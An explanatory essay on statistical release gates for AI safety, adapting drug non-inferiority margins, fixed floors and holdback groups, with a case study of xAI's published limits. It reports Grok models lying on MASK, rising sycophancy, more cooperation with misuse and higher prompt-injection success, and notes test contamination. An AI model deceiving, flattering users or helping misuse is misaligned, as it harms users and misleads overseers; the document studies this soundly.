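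An absolute margin can become too generous as medical care improves. The death rate among heart attack patients on placebo was falling, so even if streptokinase prevented the same proportion of deaths, it saved fewer lives per hundred patients. For the next drug, tenecteplase, FDA therefore used a relative margin. The control, alteplase, reduced the risk of death to at most 0.78 times the risk on placebo. To keep half that benefit, the risk on tenecteplase had to stay below 0.89 times the risk on placebo, or 0.89 / 0.78 = 1.14 times the risk on alteplase. The upper limit for this last ratio in the trial was 1.104, so tenecteplase passed.

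### How much of the effect to keep

Drug companies and statisticians questioned whether regulators should require M2. In comments on FDA's 2010 draft, posted by EFSPI (2025), a federation of statisticians in the European drug industry, reviewers argued that meeting M1 should be enough. They reasoned that a company running a placebo-controlled trial only has to show an effect above zero, and that M2 adds a subjective and often poorly understood decision. According to Pink Sheet's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, AstraZeneca, Pfizer and the main US industry association also called M2 unclear and subjective, but FDA kept its wording.

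Fleming and colleagues defend the stricter standard with figures for pneumonia patients over 50 without bacteria in the blood. About 50% of them die within 21 days if untreated, compared with 16% of those who receive an older antibiotic. A new drug with a third of that benefit would be clearly better than no treatment, but about 39% of patients would die, which is a serious harm to those who could have had the older drug. This argument seems convincing for diseases that can kill, and Fleming and colleagues accept that it may not apply to diseases that cannot do lasting damage.

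Choosing the fraction is harder. Half is the usual figure, partly because, as FDA acknowledges, keeping 60% or more would require impractically large trials. The European Medicines Agency's draft is stricter. It says that if no feasible trial can rule out a meaningful loss, the company should admit that it cannot meet the standard rather than set a margin just because it is achievable.

The two agencies also differ on drugs with other advantages. FDA may allow a wider M2 if a drug is safer or easier to tolerate than existing ones. The European draft doesn't let a company widen the margin for an advantage it only expects. The company has to demonstrate the advantage in the trial, and regulators then weigh it against any loss of efficacy. The European approach would suit AI releases better, because a developer who expects a new model to be more helpful would have to keep the same safety margin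 and argue openly for an exception if the model didn't meet it.

Requiring each release to keep a fraction of the safety training's effect would be a poor way to limit the harm rate. If a model with no safety training gives harmful help with 50% of dangerous requests and the reference does so with 1%, safety training has an effect of 49 points. A rule that kept half of that effect would allow a harm rate of 25.5%. To get a margin of 0.2 points, the developer would have to require that 99.6% of the effect be kept. The European draft makes the same objection for drugs, noting that a control's large effect does not make a large loss acceptable. The developer has to set M2 directly, by deciding how many extra harmful answers it will tolerate.

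### Choosing the control and adding a placebo arm

A control that suits one purpose may not suit another. To show that a new drug beats a placebo, researchers need a control already tested in solid placebo-controlled trials, which may be decades old. The European Medicines Agency warns that other care may have changed since then, which would undermine the constancy assumption. To show that a new drug is not much worse than current treatment, researchers should usually compare it with the best available treatment, which may never have been tested against a placebo.

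A trial with three groups avoids this conflict. Some patients receive the new drug, some the active control and some a placebo, so researchers can measure both differences directly. The European draft calls this the best design scientifically but accepts it only where patients will not suffer lasting harm, such as in a short or slowly progressing illness. Patients on the placebo can switch to a real treatment later in the trial.

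Migraine is a borderline case for placebo controls. In a trial of a drug for acute attacks, a patient on placebo has one untreated attack and can often take another medicine within two hours, but a patient on placebo in a prevention trial may go 12 to 24 weeks without effective treatment. *A victim of its own progress* argues that such long placebo periods are no longer acceptable now that good preventive drugs exist, and suggests three-group trials with a short placebo period instead.

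If even that would be unethical, researchers can sometimes give everyone the standard treatment and add either the new drug or a placebo. The FDA also suggests placebo-controlled trials in patients who cannot tolerate the standard treatment.

AI developers rarely face this dilemma. They could run the candidate, its predecessor and the first model together at every release. With 39,000 prompts per model, this would take 117,000 answers instead of 78,000 for two models, and would show both the latest change and the total change since the first model.

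### The rule for updated medical devices

US law already requires a fixed reference in one situation. Makers bring many medical devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an older device, called the predicate. Since December 2022, FDA has been able to authorise predetermined change control plans, the advance plans for updates that it proposed in 2019. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is FDA's final guidance on these plans for software that uses AI.

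These plans could have produced a chain of slightly worse devices. For example, a program might detect 87% of blocked arteries when FDA clears it, and its planned updates might lower this to 85%, 83% and then 81%. A rival's program that detects 80% would then look almost equivalent to the latest version.

The U.S. Code's *Title 21* rules out that comparison. Only the version that FDA cleared or approved before any changes were made under such a plan can serve as a predicate, so the rival would have to compare its 80% with the original 87%. Even if the updates had improved the program to 93%, the comparison would still be with 87%. The rule therefore sets a fixed reference, but it does not protect gains as a best-so-far reference would.

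The rule limits what later devices can use as a predicate, but it doesn't cover how a maker must test its own updates. FDA can require performance standards for the updates in the plan. If FDA cleared the device by comparison with a predicate, the device must also remain substantially equivalent to that predicate after the planned changes.

Chains can still form between devices, because once FDA clears the rival's program, another company can use it as a predicate. Losses could therefore accumulate with each new clearance but not with each planned update, so they should build up much more slowly.

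### Holdback groups

Companies that run websites and apps test each new feature in a separate experiment. They may also keep a small random group of real users, called a holdback group, on the old version for several months. Comparing this group with everyone else shows the combined effect of all the changes made in that time.

Adding up the results of the separate experiments would be less reliable. Companies launch the features that did well, and some of those did well by luck, so the sum will usually be too favourable. Small losses that no single experiment could detect may also show up in the total.

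A chatbot company could keep 1% of its users on the January model until the end of the year, as a holdback group, while the rest move to newer models. Both groups would use the product at the same time, with the same jailbreaks in circulation, and their requests would be real, so no model could identify them as tests. If users hold 100 million conversations and one in 10,000 leads to harm, the holdback group will have about 100 harmful conversations, which is enough to detect a 50% increase among the other users. Detecting a 10% increase would require about 8 million conversations in the holdback group.

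The company should count harm per user as well as per conversation. A more capable model may attract more use and more ambitious requests, so it could do more damage in total even if each conversation is equally safe.

Holdback groups raise an ethical problem that test prompts don't. If the newer models are safer, users in the group face an avoidable risk, and the company should move them to a newer model as soon as this becomes clear. Instead of using a holdback group, the company could send a sample of current requests to the old model without showing anyone the answers. This works well for single questions but less well for long conversations, where each message depends on the previous answer.

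### Keeping the old model available

A fixed reference is useful only while the developer can still run it. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, the part a developer could not recreate exactly. Preserving them makes long-term comparisons possible, but Anthropic did not promise to run old models through new safety tests.

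The weights are also only part of a product. To repeat an old result, a developer needs the system prompt, filters, tools and settings from that time, as well as the version from launch day.

When a company withdraws a model, outside testers such as AISI lose access to it and can no longer compare it with newer ones, even if the company still has the weights. Models with openly published weights do not have this problem, because anyone with a copy can keep running them.

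### When the reference stops being useful

An old model may become a weak standard on new attacks. Suppose the first model gave harmful answers to 1.0% of the original prompts but gives them to 8% of a set with recent jailbreaks. With a margin of 0.2 points, a new model could give harmful answers to up to 8.2% of that set and still pass. This is the same as Fleming's vancomycin problem. Keeping the original prompts as well would reveal a decline on the old attacks, but judging whether 8.2% is too high requires an absolute limit.

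Developers may have trained newer models on the old prompts, directly or by accident, so a newer model can score better on those prompts without being safer on others. Once the old prompts are saturated, the developer has to run both the newer model and the reference model on new ones.

Sometimes the developer has to replace the reference with a newer model, and each replacement can add another margin to the total allowed drift. In the ten-release example, switching to the fifth release halfway through would raise the limit from 1.2% to 1.4%. The developer can prevent this by testing the old and new references together and subtracting the loss from the margin. If the new reference is 0.15 points worse than the old one, later models can be at most 0.05 points worse than the new reference. Allowing for uncertainty in that measurement would reduce the remaining margin further.

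A fixed reference is hardest to apply to new abilities. An older chatbot that cannot use a computer would score zero on AISI's test of supply-chain attacks. Almost any capable agent would fail a comparison with that chatbot, however careful it was. A developer might then exempt these tasks from the comparison, leaving no reference for the newest and possibly most dangerous behaviour.

The developer could limit the comparison to tasks that both models can complete and count how often each model causes harm while doing them. For tasks that only the new model can do, the earlier model's score of zero is no guide to how much harm is acceptable. The first model able to do these tasks can become the reference for its successors, but the developer has to judge that model's harm rate without a comparison.

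## Setting a fixed safety floor

A safety floor is the lowest acceptable level of safety, expressed as a maximum harm rate. The developer must show that every release stays under this maximum, whatever earlier models scored. The test needs no reference model, so it still works for new attacks and abilities, where an old model is a poor guide. In the running example, the first model has a harm rate of 1.0%. Suppose the developer sets the maximum at 1.5%.

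### The test and its sample size

The developer gives the candidate n prompts and observes a harm rate r. The candidate passes if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below the maximum, L:

r + 1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n) < L.

For an 80% chance of passing a model whose true rate is p, the test needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / (L − p)²

prompts. A model at 1.0% needs about 3,100, compared with 39,000 per model for the predecessor gate. Most of that gap, a factor of 6.25, comes from the distance the test has to resolve, which is 0.5 points instead of 0.2. The remaining factor of two arises because a fixed number, unlike a reference model, has no sampling error.

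A model at 1.4% needs about 108,000 prompts because it is only 0.1 percentage points below the maximum. A developer whose models are close to the maximum therefore has to run very large tests or make the models safer.

The formula is slightly too generous. It uses the sampling error at the model's own rate, which is smaller than the error at 1.5%. With 3,100 prompts, a model can pass with up to 35 harmful answers, and a model at exactly 1.5% would do that nearly 5% of the time instead of 2.5%. To hold the error at 2.5%, the developer can use

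n = [1.96 × √(L(1 − L)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (L − p)²

and calculate the pass mark from the sampling error at 1.5%.

| True harm rate | Prompts needed, simple formula | Prompts needed, error held at 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 3,100 | 4,150 |
| 1.2% | 10,300 | 12,100 |
| 1.3% | 25,200 | 27,800 |
| 1.4% | 108,000 | 114,000 |

### Very rare harms

For the worst harms, a developer may want to limit harmful answers to one in 10,000 prompts or fewer, and most tests will then find none. If a model's true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of seeing none in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. By this "rule of three", a model that gives no harmful answers in n prompts probably has a true rate below 3/n.

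*Missing data as data* credits the rule to the statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and drug safety researchers use it routinely. In *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, researchers planned to follow 1,250 patients who took an inhaled painkiller. If none had liver problems, the rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000. They expected about 16 cases anyway, so they also followed patients who had not taken the drug.

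To show that a model gives harmful answers to fewer than one in 10,000 prompts, a developer needs 30,000 prompts without a harmful answer. This calculation allows a 5% chance of error, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* recommends a formula that works for any error level. At the 2.5% level used elsewhere in this example, the upper bound on the rate is about 3.7/n for n prompts, so the developer needs about 37,000 prompts.

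A model's true rate of harmful answers must be well below the maximum for it to pass reliably. For an 80% chance of no harmful answers in 30,000 prompts, the rate can be at most about one in 134,000. One harmful answer raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need about 47,000 prompts to show that the model meets the same maximum. The developer should decide in advance how many harmful answers to allow, since adding prompts until the model passes is another way of retrying the test.

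*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no adverse events does not show that a treatment is harmless, and that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If a grader finds no harmful answers among n responses but catches only 70% of harmful answers, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful answers rises from 3/n to about 4.3/n.

### What a floor stops and what it allows

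The floor limits the harm rate to 1.5% however many releases there are, whereas the predecessor gate alone would allow 3.0% by the tenth. But the floor still allows a rise from 1.0% to 1.5%, and a single release could account for nearly all of it.

In the earlier example, the developer submits ten candidates in turn, each 0.1 percentage points worse than the model in service. With 39,000 prompts, a candidate passes the floor if its observed harm rate is below about 1.38%. Candidates with true harm rates of 1.1%, 1.2% and 1.3% nearly always pass. A candidate at 1.4% passes a little over a third of the time, but the developer has several tries left, so the harm rate ends near 1.4%. With 195,000 prompts, the rate ends at about the same level.

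A fixed floor has no effect until models get close to it. The result with the floor is much worse than the 1.11% under a comparison with the first model. It is also worse than the 1.28% under the predecessor gate with the smaller test, but better than the 1.87% with the larger test.

A fixed floor also doesn't protect improvements. In the series of candidates that fell to 0.6% and then climbed to 1.6%, a 1.5% floor would accept the first nine, the last of them at 1.45%. With the best-so-far gate, the last accepted candidate was at 0.75%.

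### Adding a best-so-far reference

A developer can require a candidate to pass both the comparison with the best-so-far reference and the fixed floor. If b is the reference's harm rate, M is the margin and L is the floor, the candidate's true harm rate must be below both b + M and L. With a margin of 0.2 points and a floor of 1.5%, the floor is the stricter test only when the reference's harm rate is above 1.3%.

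| Situation | Reference's harm rate | Limit from the comparison | Limit from the floor | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the example | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% | Comparison |
| After an improvement | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.5% | Comparison |
| Weak first model | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.5% | Floor |
| New jailbreaks that work on old models | 8.0% | 8.2% | 1.5% | Floor |
| Task that no earlier model could do | none | none | 1.5% | Floor |

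On familiar prompts, a developer that starts at 1.0% should rarely reach the floor, because its models would fail the comparison with the reference first. The floor matters when the reference is weak, out of date or missing.

The floor test adds little burden. The developer can use the same 39,000 answers from the candidate for both tests, and a model at 1.0% is almost certain to pass the floor. As with gate-keeping for medical software, neither test needs to be stricter because there are two.

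*AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades systems against both a fixed limit and a reference. To earn the top grade, a system must give violating answers to no more than 0.1% of prompts. The other four grades compare its rate of violating answers with a reference rate taken from the two best-scoring small models with relatively open weights. A system with 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate is "Good", and one with at least three times the rate is "Poor". As open models improve, the reference should improve too, making these grades harder to earn.

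The benchmark also shows why an absolute test needs a more accurate grader than a comparison does. Its designers tuned the automatic grader to miss few harmful answers, so it wrongly flags many harmless ones. These errors affect both the tested system and the reference, and much of the error cancels in the ratio between them, but all of it remains when a system is tested against the 0.1% limit. If a grader wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless answers, even a system that gave no harmful answers would usually fail.

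### Who chooses the number

Other industries have numerical limits on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes two. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For UK nuclear plants, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

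These limits count deaths and crashes, so to justify a harm rate of 1.5%, a developer would have to estimate how many injuries the model's harmful answers lead to. Suppose users send 10 million dangerous requests a year. At 1.5%, the model gives 150,000 harmful answers, and if one in 10,000 of these contributes to a serious injury, 15 people are hurt. People could then debate whether 15 is acceptable, and a limit of five would imply a maximum harm rate of 0.5%. But nobody has a reliable figure for how often a harmful answer leads to an injury.

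Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to decide releases alone, and recommend using risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds. They also warn that a limit gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. They see regulators as ultimately the most legitimate bodies to set the limits, because doing so requires weighing harms against benefits and deciding how much to spend on prevention. A company that profits from a release is poorly placed to make those decisions for the people it puts at risk.

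A new California law has already led one company to change its harm threshold. In August 2025, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, focused its rules on requests that risked more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. By December, it had adopted the law's definition, which starts at 50 people killed or seriously injured.

### How xAI's limits fared

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have not published a maximum harm rate for everyday harms. xAI (2025) published two maximums in its August framework but gave no reasons for either. A model had to lie on fewer than half of the questions in MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. It also had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

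Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported that this coding model had lied on 71.9% of the MASK questions. xAI released it anyway, arguing that the result was not a serious concern because few people would use the model as a general assistant. The post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out that the limit made no exception for a model's intended use.

The general-purpose models stayed under the limit, but their scores rose toward it. The table also gives their sycophancy rates, or how often each accepts a user's wrong suggestion. The middle row comes from Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, and the others from xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025).

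| Model | Dishonesty on MASK (maximum 50%) | Sycophancy (no maximum) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | 7% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 47% | 10% |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 49% | 19% |

If each model answered a separate random sample of 1,000 questions, neither increase in dishonesty is statistically significant, but the total increase of 6 points is. Tests that compared each model only with the one before could therefore have missed the overall rise. The models probably answered the same questions, which would make smaller differences detectable. The series has only three models, and Grok 4 Fast was a variant of Grok 4 rather than a full successor. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published scores show no such run of increases.

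Grok 4.1 Thinking met the limit only because xAI's rule did not require a confidence interval. With 1,000 questions, the upper end of the interval for a rate of 49% is about 52%, so the model would have failed the test described above.

It is harder to judge whether xAI met its other limit. The input filter for Grok 4.1 missed 3% of restricted biology questions, but 20% when users added text designed to get past it, and the framework didn't specify which kind of question counted. The model itself may also have refused many of the questions that the filter missed.

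In December, xAI (2025) kept both limits, but the version that took effect on 30 June 2026 dropped them. xAI (2026) still refers to thresholds but does not state them, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

A failed MASK test probably wasn't why xAI changed the limit. Grok 4.20, released before the change, had a dishonesty rate of 27% on a modified version of MASK. The changes to MASK are a better reason, because a 50% rate on one version may not be equivalent to 50% on another. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, published under the company's newer name, lists a test called MASK-Rectified, and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) notes that its MASK results were corrected five days after the card's date. But xAI could have published a new limit for the new test.

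### Loosening and tightening the floor

A safety floor can drift in the same way as a reference. If a developer raises the permitted maximum from 1.5% to 1.7% for one release and to 1.9% for the next, each change looks small and every model passes. Companies sometimes revise commitments that become hard to keep, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause development.

A developer can make this harder by giving an outside body a say over any increase and announcing the new maximum before it tests the model that would benefit. It could also keep reporting whether each model meets the original maximum, so readers can see the total change.

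The developer can lower the maximum after an improvement, but should first retest the model on fresh prompts because its best score may have been due to luck. The new maximum should also leave enough room for later models to pass. A model at 0.6% with a maximum of 0.9% needs about 5,200 prompts, compared with 3,100 for a model at 1.0% with a maximum of 1.5%.

Automatic tightening gives a developer a reason to avoid producing or reporting good results, because each one sets a stricter limit for all its later models. The developer may also meet a very low maximum by refusing many harmless requests. A best-so-far reference creates the same incentives, so a developer that already uses one gains little from also tightening the floor automatically.

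MLCommons tightened its grading scale as it developed the benchmark. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), a system got the worst grade if its rate of unsafe answers was at least four times the reference's. A year later, the threshold was three times the reference's rate. The fixed limit of 0.1% stayed the same. MLCommons had less reason to resist a stricter scale than a developer would, because the change wouldn't delay a product of its own.

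### More use and worse failures

Total harm can grow even when the harm rate stays constant. If the number of dangerous requests rises from 10 million to 30 million a year, a model that answers 1.0% of them harmfully gives 300,000 harmful answers instead of 100,000. The developer would have to cut the rate to about 0.33% to keep the total unchanged. The aviation limit has the same weakness, because doubling flight-hours at the same failure rate doubles the number of failures.

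The benefits also grow with use, and some new users would otherwise have used a less safe product, so requiring every popular model to keep its total harm constant would be too strict. But a developer that reports only the rate of harm leaves out the total, which matters most to people who don't use the product and may still be hurt by it.

Failures can also become more serious. A stronger model that agrees to help with a cyberattack may produce working code where a weaker one might have failed. If the harm rate falls from 1.0% to 0.8% but the average harmful answer does three times as much damage, total damage rises by a factor of 2.4.

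xAI made a related argument when it defended Grok Code Fast 1 as a low risk partly because the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4. That is reasonable, but it should apply in both directions. If a less capable model may exceed the maximum, a more capable one should have to meet a lower maximum, and xAI's framework set the same one for all.

One remedy is to set separate maximum rates by severity. A developer might allow 1.5% for minor harms and 0.1% for serious ones, and use the rule of three to test for catastrophic ones. This fits Koessler and colleagues' definition of risk as a combination of likelihood and severity. The first version of AILuminate doesn't account for severity in its grades because it marks each answer only as violating or not, but its designers suggest a graded scale for later versions.

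### What an average can hide

A model can pass on average and still fail badly on one type of harm. Suppose a test covers ten types equally. If the model has a harm rate of 0.5% on nine and 9.5% on the tenth, its average is 1.4%, which is below the maximum.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) contains a real case. In an automated audit of how often models cooperate with misuse, the rate in chat fell from 33% for Grok 4.1 to 14% for Grok 4.20, and the rate in agent tasks fell from 24% to 18%. But when the system prompt encouraged misuse, the rate rose from 20% to 32%. xAI attributes this to the model's improved ability to follow system prompts. The average of the three rates fell from about 26% to 21%, so a maximum of 25% on the average would have rejected the older model and accepted the newer one.

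Grok 4.20 carried out 30% of the malicious tasks in the AgentHarm test, up from 14% for Grok 4.1 Thinking. The success rate of prompt injections rose from 5% to 33%. The two models' figures come from different model cards, so some of the increase may be due to changes in the tests.

An incomplete test can miss a whole subgroup. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that its earlier refusal results covered only English prompts, although the test included six languages. Those results would not have revealed that a model was less safe in Arabic or Russian.

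Separate maximums for each type of harm or group of users would expose these problems. Some harms and groups deserve a lower maximum, just as US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk limits for people in schools, hospitals and prisons. The rule of three also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drugs, but the bound is weaker for smaller subgroups. If 30,000 prompts without a harmful answer cover ten types of harm equally, the bound is one in 10,000 overall but one in 1,000 for each type.

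Testing each type separately also makes a safe model more likely to fail overall. With 3,100 prompts per type, a model at 1.0% on all ten types has an 80% chance of passing each test but only an 11% chance of passing them all. Raising the chance of passing all ten to 80% would take about 6,250 prompts per type, or 62,500 in total, still fewer than the 78,000 answers the predecessor gate needs.

### Does the number mean anything outside the test?

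A critic could object that a 1.5% rate of harmful answers on an artificial set of prompts does not correspond to any rate in the real world. The rate depends largely on which prompts the developer chooses. Suppose a model gives 200 harmful answers to 10,000 prompts, a rate of 2.0%. If the developer adds 5,000 easy prompts that the model always refuses, the rate falls to 1.3%, and the model could pass without any change in its behaviour.

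Attackers also change their prompts. AILuminate's designers acknowledge that an expert who adapts to a particular model would get unsafe answers much more often. In a preliminary study for the benchmark, the company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its attack prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of improvement.

A safety floor can be useful without predicting real-world harm. In a car crash test, engineers drive a car into a barrier at a set speed, which is unlike most accidents, but a car that does badly is probably unsafe. For a similar test of an AI model, the developer has to fix the mix of prompts beforehand and check periodically that models with higher scores also do more harm in real conversations. If the prompts change, the developer can run several models on both sets to find the maximum allowed score on the new set that matches the old one. The floor then depends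 partly on those reference models, and different models may give different answers.

This reply justifies using a floor to reject models, but passing the floor is still not strong evidence of safety. The critic of xAI's framework made the same point about its limits, which a model could meet while lying on almost half the questions. But because xAI had published a limit, the critic could show that Grok Code Fast 1 had exceeded it, at 71.9%. The 2026 framework has no published limit that an outsider could compare that figure with.
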